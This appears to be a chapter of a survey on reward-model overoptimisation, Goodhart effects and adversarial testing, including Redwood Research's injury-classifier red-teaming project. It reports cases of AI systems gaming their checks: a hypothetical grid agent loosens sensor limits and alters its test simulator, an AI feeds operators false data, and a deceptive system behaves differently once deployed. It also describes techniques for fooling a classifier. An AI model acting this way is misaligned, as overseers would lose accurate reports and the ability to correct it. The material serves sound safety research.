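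The bound's dependence on M comes from counting the labelled responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average about 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. Even a policy that always found the best relevant labelled response would do only as well as the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which is about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the mean. This ceiling rises very slowly with M. If p were 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 37%. The paper also constructs a dataset and a reward model that come within a constant factor of the bound, even when the labels are noisy.

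Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold reward. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, had the gold model compare them in pairs, and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M.

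However, a curve in plain log M explained 99.0%, so the data for that model barely distinguish the predicted law from its closest alternative. Plain log M fit very slightly better with noisy labels, while the square root fit better for the two larger reward models. The experiment is good evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, but weaker evidence for the exact form. It also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and the preferences came from a model instead of people.

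The practical advice is to raise the KL budget K only as fast as log(pM), so doubling K requires squaring the number of relevant comparisons. Putting all of a policy's probability on a set with base probability e requires a KL divergence of ln(1/e) nats, so a budget of ln M is just enough to put all of it on a set with base probability 1/M. A set much rarer than that will probably not appear among M comparisons. The advice therefore amounts to limiting optimisation so that the policy cannot concentrate entirely on sets the comparisons probably missed.

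The bound does not guarantee against rare disagreements, because it assumes that all rewards are independent and normally distributed. This assumption excludes the case where the reward model wildly overrates a small set of responses. The bound also levels off past the recommended budget instead of falling, so it cannot explain why gold rewards fall in practice.

### Light and heavy tails

One explanation for the fall is the size of the largest errors. The learned score can be treated as the true value plus an error. If the two are independent and both normally distributed, choosing responses with high scores selects for both value and error, in proportion to their variances. The true value then rises less than the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues made this calculation and pointed out that their own curves did fall, so their reward models' errors must have been of some other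 kind.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are heavy-tailed. A normal distribution is *light-tailed*, so its extreme values are much rarer.

If a base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an average score as high as anyone likes while its KL divergence from the base policy is as close to zero as anyone likes. The proof uses a policy that gives responses scoring above a very high threshold t a total probability of c/t, for any chosen c. This adds at least about c to the average score, whatever t is. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times ln(1/P), where P is the base policy's probability of scoring above t. With heavy tails, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence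 shrinks towards zero as t increases.

Suppose the probability that a response from the base policy scores above t is 1/t³. Putting 1% of the probability on scores above 1,000 raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.15 nats. Putting one part in 100,000 on scores above a million also raises the average by at least 10, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. A policy that close to the base policy produces almost entirely the same responses, so if true values are light-tailed, their average hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for this outcome, in which the learned score rises greatly but the true value is no better than before. The name refers to the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.

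If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's true value grows without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty. A similar division between light-tailed and heavy-tailed cases holds if the developer instead keeps only responses that score above a threshold and raises the threshold.

The encouraging theorem requires errors to be independent of true value, though the heavy-tailed one does not. It is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from the paper, true value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The learned score has errors with standard deviation 2 on responses whose value is between −1 and 1, and no error on any others. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large positive error, because responses good enough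 to earn that score without error are far rarer. However high the score threshold, the average true value of responses above it does not exceed 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, optimisation still improves the goal, even if they are correlated. But they also constructed a case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst outcomes. In that case, optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, and a lighter tail on the error makes the goal fall faster. The weight of the tail therefore helps predict the effect of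 optimisation only if the error and the goal are roughly unrelated.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the score distributions from two real reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They began with random sampling. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

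Sampling reveals little about the far tail, so they also ran an adversarial search on Starling. An algorithm repeatedly swapped tokens in a sequence of 133 to push the score up. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of about −0.33 for the chatbot's own writing. But the chatbot would write that sequence with probability of around 10^−582. A policy that used it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would have a KL divergence of

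0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats

and would raise its average score by only about 0.026. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could draw every answer from the best one in 600,000 ordinary responses, which would score far higher. A policy under a KL limit therefore has no reason to use the string. The search had found an error that someone could paste into the reward model but that training was very unlikely to exploit.

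This is fairly good news about those two models. It is weaker evidence about other models, because the search covered a tiny part of the space of sequences and looked for high scores regardless of fluency, unlike adversaries trained to write plausible responses that a reward model overrates. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues still saw the gold reward fall, which Kwa and colleagues thought was most likely because error and quality were not independent.

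One experiment had to create the heavy-tailed case artificially. It treated a reward model's score as the true value, added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared, and trained a small language model on the total while holding its KL divergence near 0.5 nats. Halfway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" too often. By the end, it wrote little else, and its reward had passed a billion. In simulations of best-of-n, true value kept rising up to n = 65,536 when the errors were normal, but with most of the heavy-tailed errors it began to fall somewhere between a hundred and a few thousand draws.

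### When a capable optimiser is worse than a random one

In catastrophic Goodhart, optimisation leaves things about as good as before. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when optimisation makes them much worse. It compares two robots that don't know what their designer wants. The first, a humanoid with an untrained network for a controller, also knows nothing about the world, and it falls over and lies there. The second, a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward, understands the world perfectly and rearranges it to suit that reward. Marklund et al. call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between the two robots' levels of performance.

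Random behaviour is safe in their model because causing an extreme outcome takes skill. Skilled optimisation is catastrophic under several conditions. Good outcomes must be rare among those a capable agent could bring about. The designer must fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, without knowing which outcomes will turn out to be attainable. The value of one outcome must reveal nothing about the value of any other, and which outcomes are attainable must be unrelated to which are good. They then prove that a safe learned objective needs to contain at least

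D / a bits of information about the intended objective

where a is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two weighted coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold. The other does so with a probability close to the value that an arbitrary objective achieves. D is large when good outcomes are rare.

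Roughly, D measures the information needed to pick out a good outcome, and 1/a is the number of good outcomes the designer has to pick out. Picking out only one is no use if the agent cannot reach it, so the objective has to include a great many alternatives.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves 0.001, and any particular outcome is attainable one time in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the objective needs about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A human comparison supplies at most one bit, so providing that much information would take about four billion comparisons or more, over 13,000 times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or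 billions of them.

One example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce the number of cuts, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a large blackout. The designer could forbid each trick after noticing it, but could not list them all in advance.

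The bound depends on demanding conditions, some of which describe current systems poorly. Values generalise, so someone who learns that one invented citation is bad can infer a good deal about others, and reward models can predict human choices on responses outside their training data. Marklund and colleagues extend the bound to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the number of bits required could remain just as large. But they still assume that knowing the value of one group doesn't help predict the value of another. Reward models also start from language models trained on a vast amount of human writing, and any information that writing contains about people's wishes counts towards the required bits.

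Developers can also change the objective after seeing its effects, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering chatbot. The theorem covers only an objective fixed at the outset, and the paper describes continual feedback as one of the more promising remedies. The theorem also does not cover a model that developers train for a limited time and then deploy unchanged, as they do with most chatbots today. Such a model may not be maximising anything. The result is best read as a warning about a much more capable agent that has wide freedom of action and pursues one fixed objective as far as possible.

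The other main theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more relevant to current practice. It concerns an agent that a KL penalty keeps close to the best policies available to someone ignorant of both the world and the designer's wishes. However little information about the intended objective is available, there is some learned objective and some strength of optimisation with which the agent does better than those policies, so limited capability can be both safe and useful. The theorem requires only that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others.

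The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists, but not how to find it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. The argument seems too strong where a developer has a trustworthy gold reward, since the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues chose using results from milder optimisation also predicted the results of stronger optimisation. It is more persuasive for a capable agent whose worst outcomes nobody has yet seen or can safely test.

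### How far a clean sample reaches

A developer can combine the change-of-distribution bound with the rule of three. If N random responses from the base policy contain no disagreement, the disagreement rate e is probably below 3/N, and best-of-n then picks a bad response with probability at most 3n/N. Keeping that bound at 1% takes 300n responses with no disagreement. That is 4,800 responses for best-of-16, which a small team could read in a couple of weeks, and 300,000 for best-of-1,000. The guarantee weakens in direct proportion to n, but more sampling can restore it.

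The guarantee weakens far faster under a KL budget. The table shows how many clean draws are needed to guarantee, at the same 95% confidence, that no policy within the budget produces more than 1% bad responses.

| KL budget | Clean draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | about 1,900 |
| 0.1 nats | about 18 million |
| 1 nat | about 2 × 10^46 |

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n tests reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base policy. At that distance, a random sample from the base policy gives almost no guarantee about the worst case. The worst case occurs only if the reward model greatly overrates some rare set of outputs and the training method finds that set.

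The remedy is to sample again from the new policy after optimising. This gives a limit that holds regardless of the KL divergence, and it takes no more reading than the original sample. Optimisation even helps the tester, because an invented trial that the base policy produced once in a million responses is hard to miss once it appears in one in ten.

This works only if the overseer recognises the disagreement. Optimisation selects for responses that a model of human judgement has overrated, and a hurried human may well overrate them too, so somebody has to look up the citations. The scores recorded during training can't replace that work, at least with a pass/fail checker. Moya and colleagues proved that if only the checker's verdicts are available, the complete training record looks the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong.

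## Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022 Redwood Research, a non-profit AI alignment laboratory, tried to build a text filter that would never let descriptions of injuries through. It tested the filter on a large random sample and also paid people to search for failures, so the two methods can be compared on the same system. Redwood first announced the results as a success, then published a correction.

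### A filter for fan fiction

The system received three sentences of a story, the *prompt*, and had to add one more, the *completion*, without introducing a new physical injury to any character. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a more powerful system might cause. Ziegler and colleagues chose this task because people can recognise an injury without expert training and small models can do the task acceptably well.

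No program can reliably check for injuries, so people had to judge them. Ziegler defended this reliance on human judgment in a podcast interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said that real tasks will often be just as hard to specify formally, and that researchers with an automatic checker may be tempted to use it far more often than they could consult people.

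The labellers used a detailed definition of injury, which covered anything at least as serious as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A completion also failed if it revealed that an injury in the prompt was worse than a reader would have expected. Labellers went by the most natural reading of the text, so a completion could fail for only hinting at an injury.

The *generator*, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo trained on an archive of fan fiction, wrote the completions. A 304-million-parameter classifier read each prompt and completion together and scored them for injury. If the score was too high, the filter discarded the completion and the generator tried again, up to 100 times. A catastrophic failure was an injurious completion that the filter accepted.

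The first classifier was trained on 166,210 *snippets*, each a prompt with its completion. Injuries are rare in random snippets, so the team used simple rules to look for likely ones, such as the word "sliced" near a mention of a weapon, with no mention of food nearby. About 10% of the resulting snippets were injurious. Labellers could answer "Unsure", and the team counted those answers as injuries in training to make the classifier more cautious.

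### The price of a very low threshold

The classifier's scores ran from 0 to 1. Redwood set each classifier's threshold between 0.0017 and 0.0021, far below the obvious choice of 0.5. To choose these thresholds, the team asked contractors to compare pairs of completions for quality, then simulated the filter at different settings. It took the lowest threshold at which filtered text would, with 95% confidence, win more than 48% of comparisons against unfiltered text, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

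At these settings, the filter rejected 24.5% to 27.8% of harmless snippets. This barely reduced story quality, because the generator could produce another completion whenever one was rejected. In a final test on 5,000 prompts, filtered completions won 49.2% to 49.6% of comparisons against unfiltered ones, and each classifier left at most 13 prompts without an acceptable completion.

The choice of task helped limit the damage from such a cautious filter, because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler agreed with Filan that the filter would probably do more damage on a task with fewer good answers. In Go, for example, a player often has only a few good moves.

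Much of the system's reliability came from the threshold. The unfiltered generator introduced an injury in 2.4% of random snippets. Before training the classifier on any adversarial examples, Redwood estimated that the filter reduced this rate about 800-fold, to 0.003%.

### Three attacks

Redwood then attacked the classifier in three rounds, training a new one after each round on everything collected so far.

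In the first round, contractors wrote their own snippets on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. This limit was much looser than the thresholds the filter later used, so it brought in more examples, though perhaps less representative ones. The round added 1,492 training snippets, 46% of which the labellers judged injurious.

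The second round was automatic except for the labelling. The team asked GPT-3 to paraphrase the contractors' snippets, changing names and details but keeping the events, until it had 5 to 10 paraphrases of each original that the classifier accepted. It discarded the rest. People can check a snippet much faster than they can write one, so this produced 12,514 training snippets, but only 21% were injurious.

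For the third round, the team built a tool for rewriting injurious snippets. A contractor edited a snippet until its score dropped, but had to keep the injury. Clicking on a token opened a list of replacements that a second language model had chosen to fit the context, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The tool also highlighted the tokens that most affected the score, which it identified by calculating how sharply the score would respond to a small change in each token's numerical representation. This gave 4,904 training snippets, 62% of them injurious.

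One recorded session with the tool lasted 23 minutes. In the original completion, the narrator expects to search through more than a hundred bodies in one building, and the snippet scored 0.67. A few suggested replacements, including a rifle for a pair of binoculars, lowered the score to 0.27, and more lowered it to 0.066. The contractor then added a clause by hand about finding a survivor, which raised the score to 0.11. Another set of suggestions, which made the bodies "mummified" and "rotting", lowered it to 0.0059, and another edit by hand raised it to 0.072. After four more minutes of editing, the snippet scored 0.002, just below the threshold of the classifier being attacked.

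The team also tried to automate the search. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed strongly. The disputed snippets were often harmless ones that one classifier had wrongly rejected, and they were not very varied. A more basic difficulty was that an automatic attacker needs a reliable way to check whether a snippet is still injurious after rewording, and a model that could do this would be a better filter than the one under attack. Ziegler later told Filan that the team had perhaps overstated this argument. An automatic attacker can still suggest snippets for people to label, and those labels add information that neither model had.

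### Two measurements of the same classifiers

Redwood compared four classifiers. The first had no adversarial training, and each later one added training data from one more attack. Redwood removed an ordinary snippet for each adversarial one it added, so all four classifiers trained on the same number of snippets, 166,210.

For the random test, contractors labelled 100,033 new snippets twice each, and a third person settled any disagreement. They found 2,447 injurious snippets. The four classifiers missed 2, 3, 2 and 2 of them.

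Two misses in 2,447 is a false negative rate of 0.08%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.30%. A sample of this size would contain two or more misses only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and two or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the top. Three misses give an interval from 0.03% to 0.36%, which overlaps almost completely with the first, so the sample doesn't show which classifier has the lower false negative rate.

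A tester could have ranked the classifiers with a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one classifier missed half as many injuries as another, a tester using a separate sample for each would need about 2.3 million snippets per classifier, enough for the worse one to miss about 45 injuries. Redwood put the cost of labelling 30,000 snippets at about $10,000, so labelling each sample would have cost around $750,000.

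The rate at which a reader would meet an injury also depends on how many completions the filter rejects before accepting one, not only on the share of injurious snippets that the classifier misses. In the middle of a sword fight, the filter might reject nineteen completions before accepting the twentieth, which gives it twenty chances to make a mistake. The team therefore weighted each accepted snippet in its sample by one divided by the share of completions that the filter accepted for that prompt, estimated from 100 fresh completions. The resulting failure rates ranged from one output in 45,000 to one in 20,000.

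The intervals around these estimates all start at zero, which cannot be right because the sample contained failures. The team calculated them by *bootstrapping*, or repeatedly redrawing a sample from its own data. With only two failures in the data, about one redraw in seven contains no failures. Ziegler and colleagues warned that the upper ends of the intervals were probably too low, since the sample might have missed a few failures on heavily weighted prompts.

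For the search test, contractors attacked the classifiers with the rewriting tool over 14 days. Each day, the team assigned each contractor a random classifier without revealing which it was. The team divided the total time contractors clocked on each classifier by the number of successful rewrites. A rewrite succeeded only if it scored below the threshold the filter used and other contractors confirmed that it described an injury. In a smaller experiment, contractors attacked the first and last classifiers both with and without the tool.

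The table gives the results for those two classifiers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measurement | No adversarial training | Training on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| False negative rate | 0.08% (0.01% to 0.30%) | 0.08% (0.01% to 0.30%) |
| Estimated injury rate after filtering | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |
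| Minutes per failure with the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes per failure without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

The last classifier was clearly better than the first by the search measure, and the intervals do not overlap. This difference was detectable because contractors produced about 1,330 confirmed failures across the four classifiers, whereas the random sample contained only four different snippets that any classifier missed.

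Redwood also ran each classifier on the rewrites aimed at the others. Later classifiers caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier ones. Rewrites that fooled the last classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses existed before the retraining.

### The failures that each method found

Random sampling found failures in every version of the classifier, though they were rare and most were debatable. Of the four snippets, the researchers thought only one was clearly injurious, a remark that mentions a character who has died. The last classifier caught that one but missed a line telling a character that he "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean that he had been ill or drunk. All four classifiers missed a snippet that hints at a death in a past life.

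The classifiers missed so few snippets that the miss counts depended as much on the labels as on the classifiers. The first two labellers disagreed about 391 of the random snippets, more than a hundred times the number that any classifier missed. A slightly stricter reading of "injury" might have left the last classifier with no misses, and a looser one could have given it several more.

The search cost less per failure than random sampling, but it found different failures. In its first announcement, Redwood said that finding one failure by sampling filtered stories would have cost $10,000, while finding one with the tool cost $8, and called the search about a thousand times cheaper. But the contractors could write any completion they liked, including sentences the generator would almost never produce, whereas a reader might eventually have met a failure from the random sample in a story.

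Ziegler's reason for allowing such sentences was that a future generator trying to get something past the filter would not keep to its usual style, so it makes sense to ask how hard the filter is to fool for someone who can write anything. There was also a practical reason, since a further restriction would have confused the contractors and slowed them down.

The later experiment also showed that nearly all of the thousandfold saving came from having a person deliberately look for failures. Contractors without the tool needed 20 minutes per failure, and the tool made the search about one and a half times as fast.

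### Time per failure as a measure

Ziegler told Filan that the two measurements correspond loosely to two ways a deceptive AI system might misbehave. The system could behave well throughout training, then misbehave once it saw an obvious sign that its developers had deployed it. Searching for failures in unusual situations tests for this. The system could also fail at random, so rarely that testers would probably see no failures, but some would eventually occur in a large deployment. Only a low failure rate on ordinary cases guards against that. The injury classifier was not deceptive, but the distinction explains why Redwood wanted both measurements.

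Time per failure is useful because it measures how much effort an attack takes, and it rises noticeably when a classifier gets harder to fool, long before a random sample would reveal a change. Assigning contractors at random, without naming the classifier, also removed a source of bias, since skilled attackers might otherwise have concentrated on one classifier.

The main weakness of adversarial search is that its results depend on who is searching and what they count as a success. The contractors' failures were mostly indirect. One implies a miscarriage without naming it, and in another a prearranged text message about snow signals that somebody has been wounded. A researcher looking for a blatant failure took about an hour to produce a completion that begins "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and continues with a list of naval tactics. The contractors' average of 26 minutes is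 therefore weak evidence of how long blatant failures take to find, or of whether adversarial training had made them harder to find.

Redwood's labelling also made the measure less precise. Because of a misunderstanding with a vendor, the test labellers had no "Unsure" option, and the team removed it for the adversarial examples too, for consistency. As a result, many borderline rewrites counted as injuries. If contractors had needed to write clear injuries, they would have taken longer, and nobody knows whether the times would still have doubled.

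Even at face value, a doubling is a modest gain. An attacker who could break the first filter in a quarter of an hour could break the last in under half an hour, which would hardly deter anyone with a reason to try. Redwood had originally hoped for a system in which nobody could find a failure.

### From first claims to correction

The claims became smaller as the evidence improved. The conference abstract by Ziegler and colleagues reports that adversarial training tripled the time needed to find a failure without the tool. The final paper reports that the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes and calls this a doubling. "Tripling" was the more flattering word, but the data rule out neither, because the intervals on the two averages are wide enough that the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4-fold to 3.4-fold.

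The estimate of how much the tool helped shrank much more. An earlier version of the paper described an informal trial in which a single contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and one in three and a half hours without it, a tenfold difference. When the team measured several contractors properly, the difference was 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold.

In September 2022 the team published a correction, which Ziegler posted under his forum username (dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*). He regretted that the first announcement's tone had been too positive and admitted that the project had fallen well short of its aim. Random sampling still found failures, adversarial training had not reduced their rate, and blatant failures remained.

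The first announcement had already reported that adversarial training made no visible difference on random snippets, so the correction mostly changed the emphasis on that point. The correction's wording is a little too strong for the data. Two misses before and two after are compatible with a large improvement or a large deterioration. If the two results had come from separate samples, the 95% interval for the ratio of the miss rates would run from 1/14 to 14. Looser thresholds provide better evidence, because each classifier misses more injuries and differences should be easier to see. Ziegler and colleagues tried 20 thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1 and found no meaningful difference between the classifiers. Large effects on ordinary text therefore seem unlikely, but a small one could easily have been missed.

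The correction reported two new results. The first was another blatant failure, which a researcher found with the rewriting tool in around 40 minutes. A character again dies instantly, but the classifier gave the snippet a score of 0.001, below all of Redwood's thresholds. One reader gave the text to GPT-3, which recognised the injury when it went through the passage line by line. The team replied that they would expect this, since the researcher had designed the snippet to fool only Redwood's classifier. They cared more about how easily the same tools could find a failure in any model they were used on.

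The second result was that the classifier had never properly learned the adversarial examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as harmless, although people had labelled 67% of them injurious. Yet according to the paper, it missed very few rewrites of this kind at the filter's threshold, which was about 0.002. A snippet that scored 0.01 would count as harmless at the first threshold but be caught at the second. Training had apparently raised the scores of these snippets slightly, enough for the filter to catch most of the injurious ones, without teaching the classifier to recognise the injuries in them.

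### Why the filter stayed breakable

The team blamed the poor fit on the small model and limited data. People had written or rewritten only about 6,000 of the adversarial training examples, too few for a model of this size to learn much from.

Most of the examples were also too subtle. Contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to only hint at the injury. In a typical case, one character says that another made something "look so damned easy yesterday", and the reader can tell only from the prompt that this refers to slitting a throat. The classifier was trained on many hints like this and few undisguised deaths, so it isn't surprising that it could still miss the latter. dmz suggested rewarding contractors for the most egregious injuries they could get past the classifier.

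Redwood also retrained the classifier too rarely, updating it only once while contractors were collecting examples with the tool. Many contractors found a simple trick that worked and used it repeatedly. With frequent retraining on small batches, each trick might soon have stopped working, and contractors would have had to explore other parts of the space.

The most serious doubt about the doubling is that text from the rewriting tool tends to read oddly, with words like "perchance" and unexpected capitals. The classifier may have learned to distrust this style without getting any better at detecting injuries. If it did, contractors who used the same tool in the final test would have taken longer to find each failure, as Redwood observed. The team thought this probably explained much of the measured gain. Unaided contractors, whose text did not pass through the tool, also took twice as long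 to find each failure, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the classifier had also trained on handwritten attacks and may have learned patterns particular to those as well.

More rounds might have fixed this problem. Once the classifier blocked everything that looked like an attack, contractors would have had to write snippets indistinguishable from ordinary fan fiction, which the classifier could catch only by detecting the injury. The team expected the problem to persist with much more powerful systems, which may learn to defend against particular attacks without becoming reliable in general.

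For these reasons, Redwood did not consider the project a clear negative result. It took the outcome as evidence that a team that makes many mistakes will not easily achieve robustness, and as weak evidence about what a better-run project could achieve. That seems fair, because an experiment in which the classifier hardly learned its adversarial examples is a poor test of whether learning them would help. For the same reason, the project offers little support for adversarial training as a route to very high reliability.

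### Competent catastrophes

Finally, the team criticized the task itself, because a classifier that doesn't understand a sentence may accept an injury by accident, however it was trained. Christiano calls this a benign failure, and a larger model usually fixes it. Redwood could have improved its results considerably by using one, but would have learned little about how to stop a capable system from doing something harmful that it fully understands.

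The broad definition of injury made matters worse, because passing the test came to depend on catching hints. Ziegler told Filan that he would now define the real catastrophe narrowly and use a wider definition in training, to leave a margin of safety. Redwood had used the wide definition for both, so missing a hint about a past life counted as a catastrophe, just as missing a character's explicit death would have.

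In the correction, the team proposed studying *competent catastrophes* instead, which are failures that only a capable system can produce. The team's real-world example is an AI that hacks into the data centre where it runs and feeds its operators false data so that everything looks normal. A system could not do this just by misreading a sentence. A capable system also needs no extra skill to avoid this kind of failure, because it only has to refrain. The team counted that among its main reasons for optimism about alignment.

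Redwood could have brought the story task closer to this by counting only vividly described injuries as failures and by training the generator itself to avoid them instead of adding a filter. A model too weak to describe an injury vividly would then almost never fail, and any model that did fail would have to know something about how such descriptions work, so it should be able to learn to leave them out. The team hoped this was true but had not tested it. Competent failures may also be harder to find, because a capable system might recognise that it is being tested.

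Redwood never ran the revised experiment, which would have meant starting almost from scratch. The team moved to simpler tasks that a program could check, which let it test attacks and training methods much faster. It also worked on the theory of *relaxed adversarial training*, in which the attacker can describe a situation where the system would fail without constructing the exact input. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt said the theoretical work had been reasonable to attempt but "didn't go anywhere".

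## Searching for responses that reward models overrate

Developers usually test a reward model by setting aside some of the response pairs that people have judged, then counting how often the model scores the preferred response higher. This takes little extra work because the labels already exist. But developers mostly want to know how good a policy trained on the reward model will be, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have found that accuracy on held-out pairs does not reliably predict that.

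### Accuracy as a predictor

The best evidence that a reward model's accuracy on a test predicts how well it chooses responses comes from best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which require the model to pick the one good response out of four. It also had each model choose the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a model's test score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

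They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy by reinforcement learning. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The policy and all the reward models descend from the same Llama base model, so "lineage" in the table refers to later training.

| Reward models | Test score | Best-of-16 result | Trained policy's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, decent scores (9) | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
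| Same lineage, poor scores (3) | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on other prompts (2) | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage (3) | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A poor test score was a useful warning, but scores above about 50 predicted almost nothing about the policy. The three highest-scoring reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses, yet training against them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues recorded the best checkpoint of each run, so their figures don't show which policies would have got worse with further training.

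Part of the explanation is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, however accurate the reward model is. They also moved a gold reward's scores closer together without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model. A policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly.

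Across these six reward models, accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts. The variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83, and an average of variance and accuracy had one of 0.94. The negative correlation is weaker evidence against accuracy than it seems, because Razin and colleagues built one of the six models to separate accuracy from variance, and because the gain after one pass mostly reflects how fast gold reward rises. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could start to fall.

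In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a later study from largely the same group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary selection of reward models. They trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They also tried a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the bad response scores below the policy's average, since training will not make such a response more common. This measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

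Accuracy can also fail to reveal when a policy will get worse as its reward rises, which is a more serious problem than slow training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The first scored 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and the second 87.9%, and they were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. When each was used to train the same initial policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the first model collapsed while the one trained with the second kept improving.

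Lai and colleagues trace the difference to right answers given for wrong reasons. In one of their examples, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but its reason is that the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained on that preference may learn to write bullet points. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of the first model's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 20.1% for the second. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in other ways, and a model's written reasons may not be what determines its verdict. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, describes a similar case in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make responses longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more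 stable. It also found that a better benchmark score did not necessarily mean a better policy.

### A second reward model in place of the overseer

Held-out pairs consist of responses that somebody happened to collect, and they may include few or none of the kind that optimisation will multiply. To find those, a tester can search for them directly. For a prompt x, the task is to find the response y that maximises

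r(x, y) − g(x, y)

where r is the learned score and g the intended one. A computer can calculate r in a fraction of a second, but g requires a person to read the response carefully, and a search may need many thousands of evaluations.

One way round this is to replace g with a second reward model. Two models trained on the same comparisons in a different order tend to agree where the comparisons determine which response is better. Elsewhere, each model generalises differently. If one scores a response high and the other scores it very low, at least one of them is wrong.

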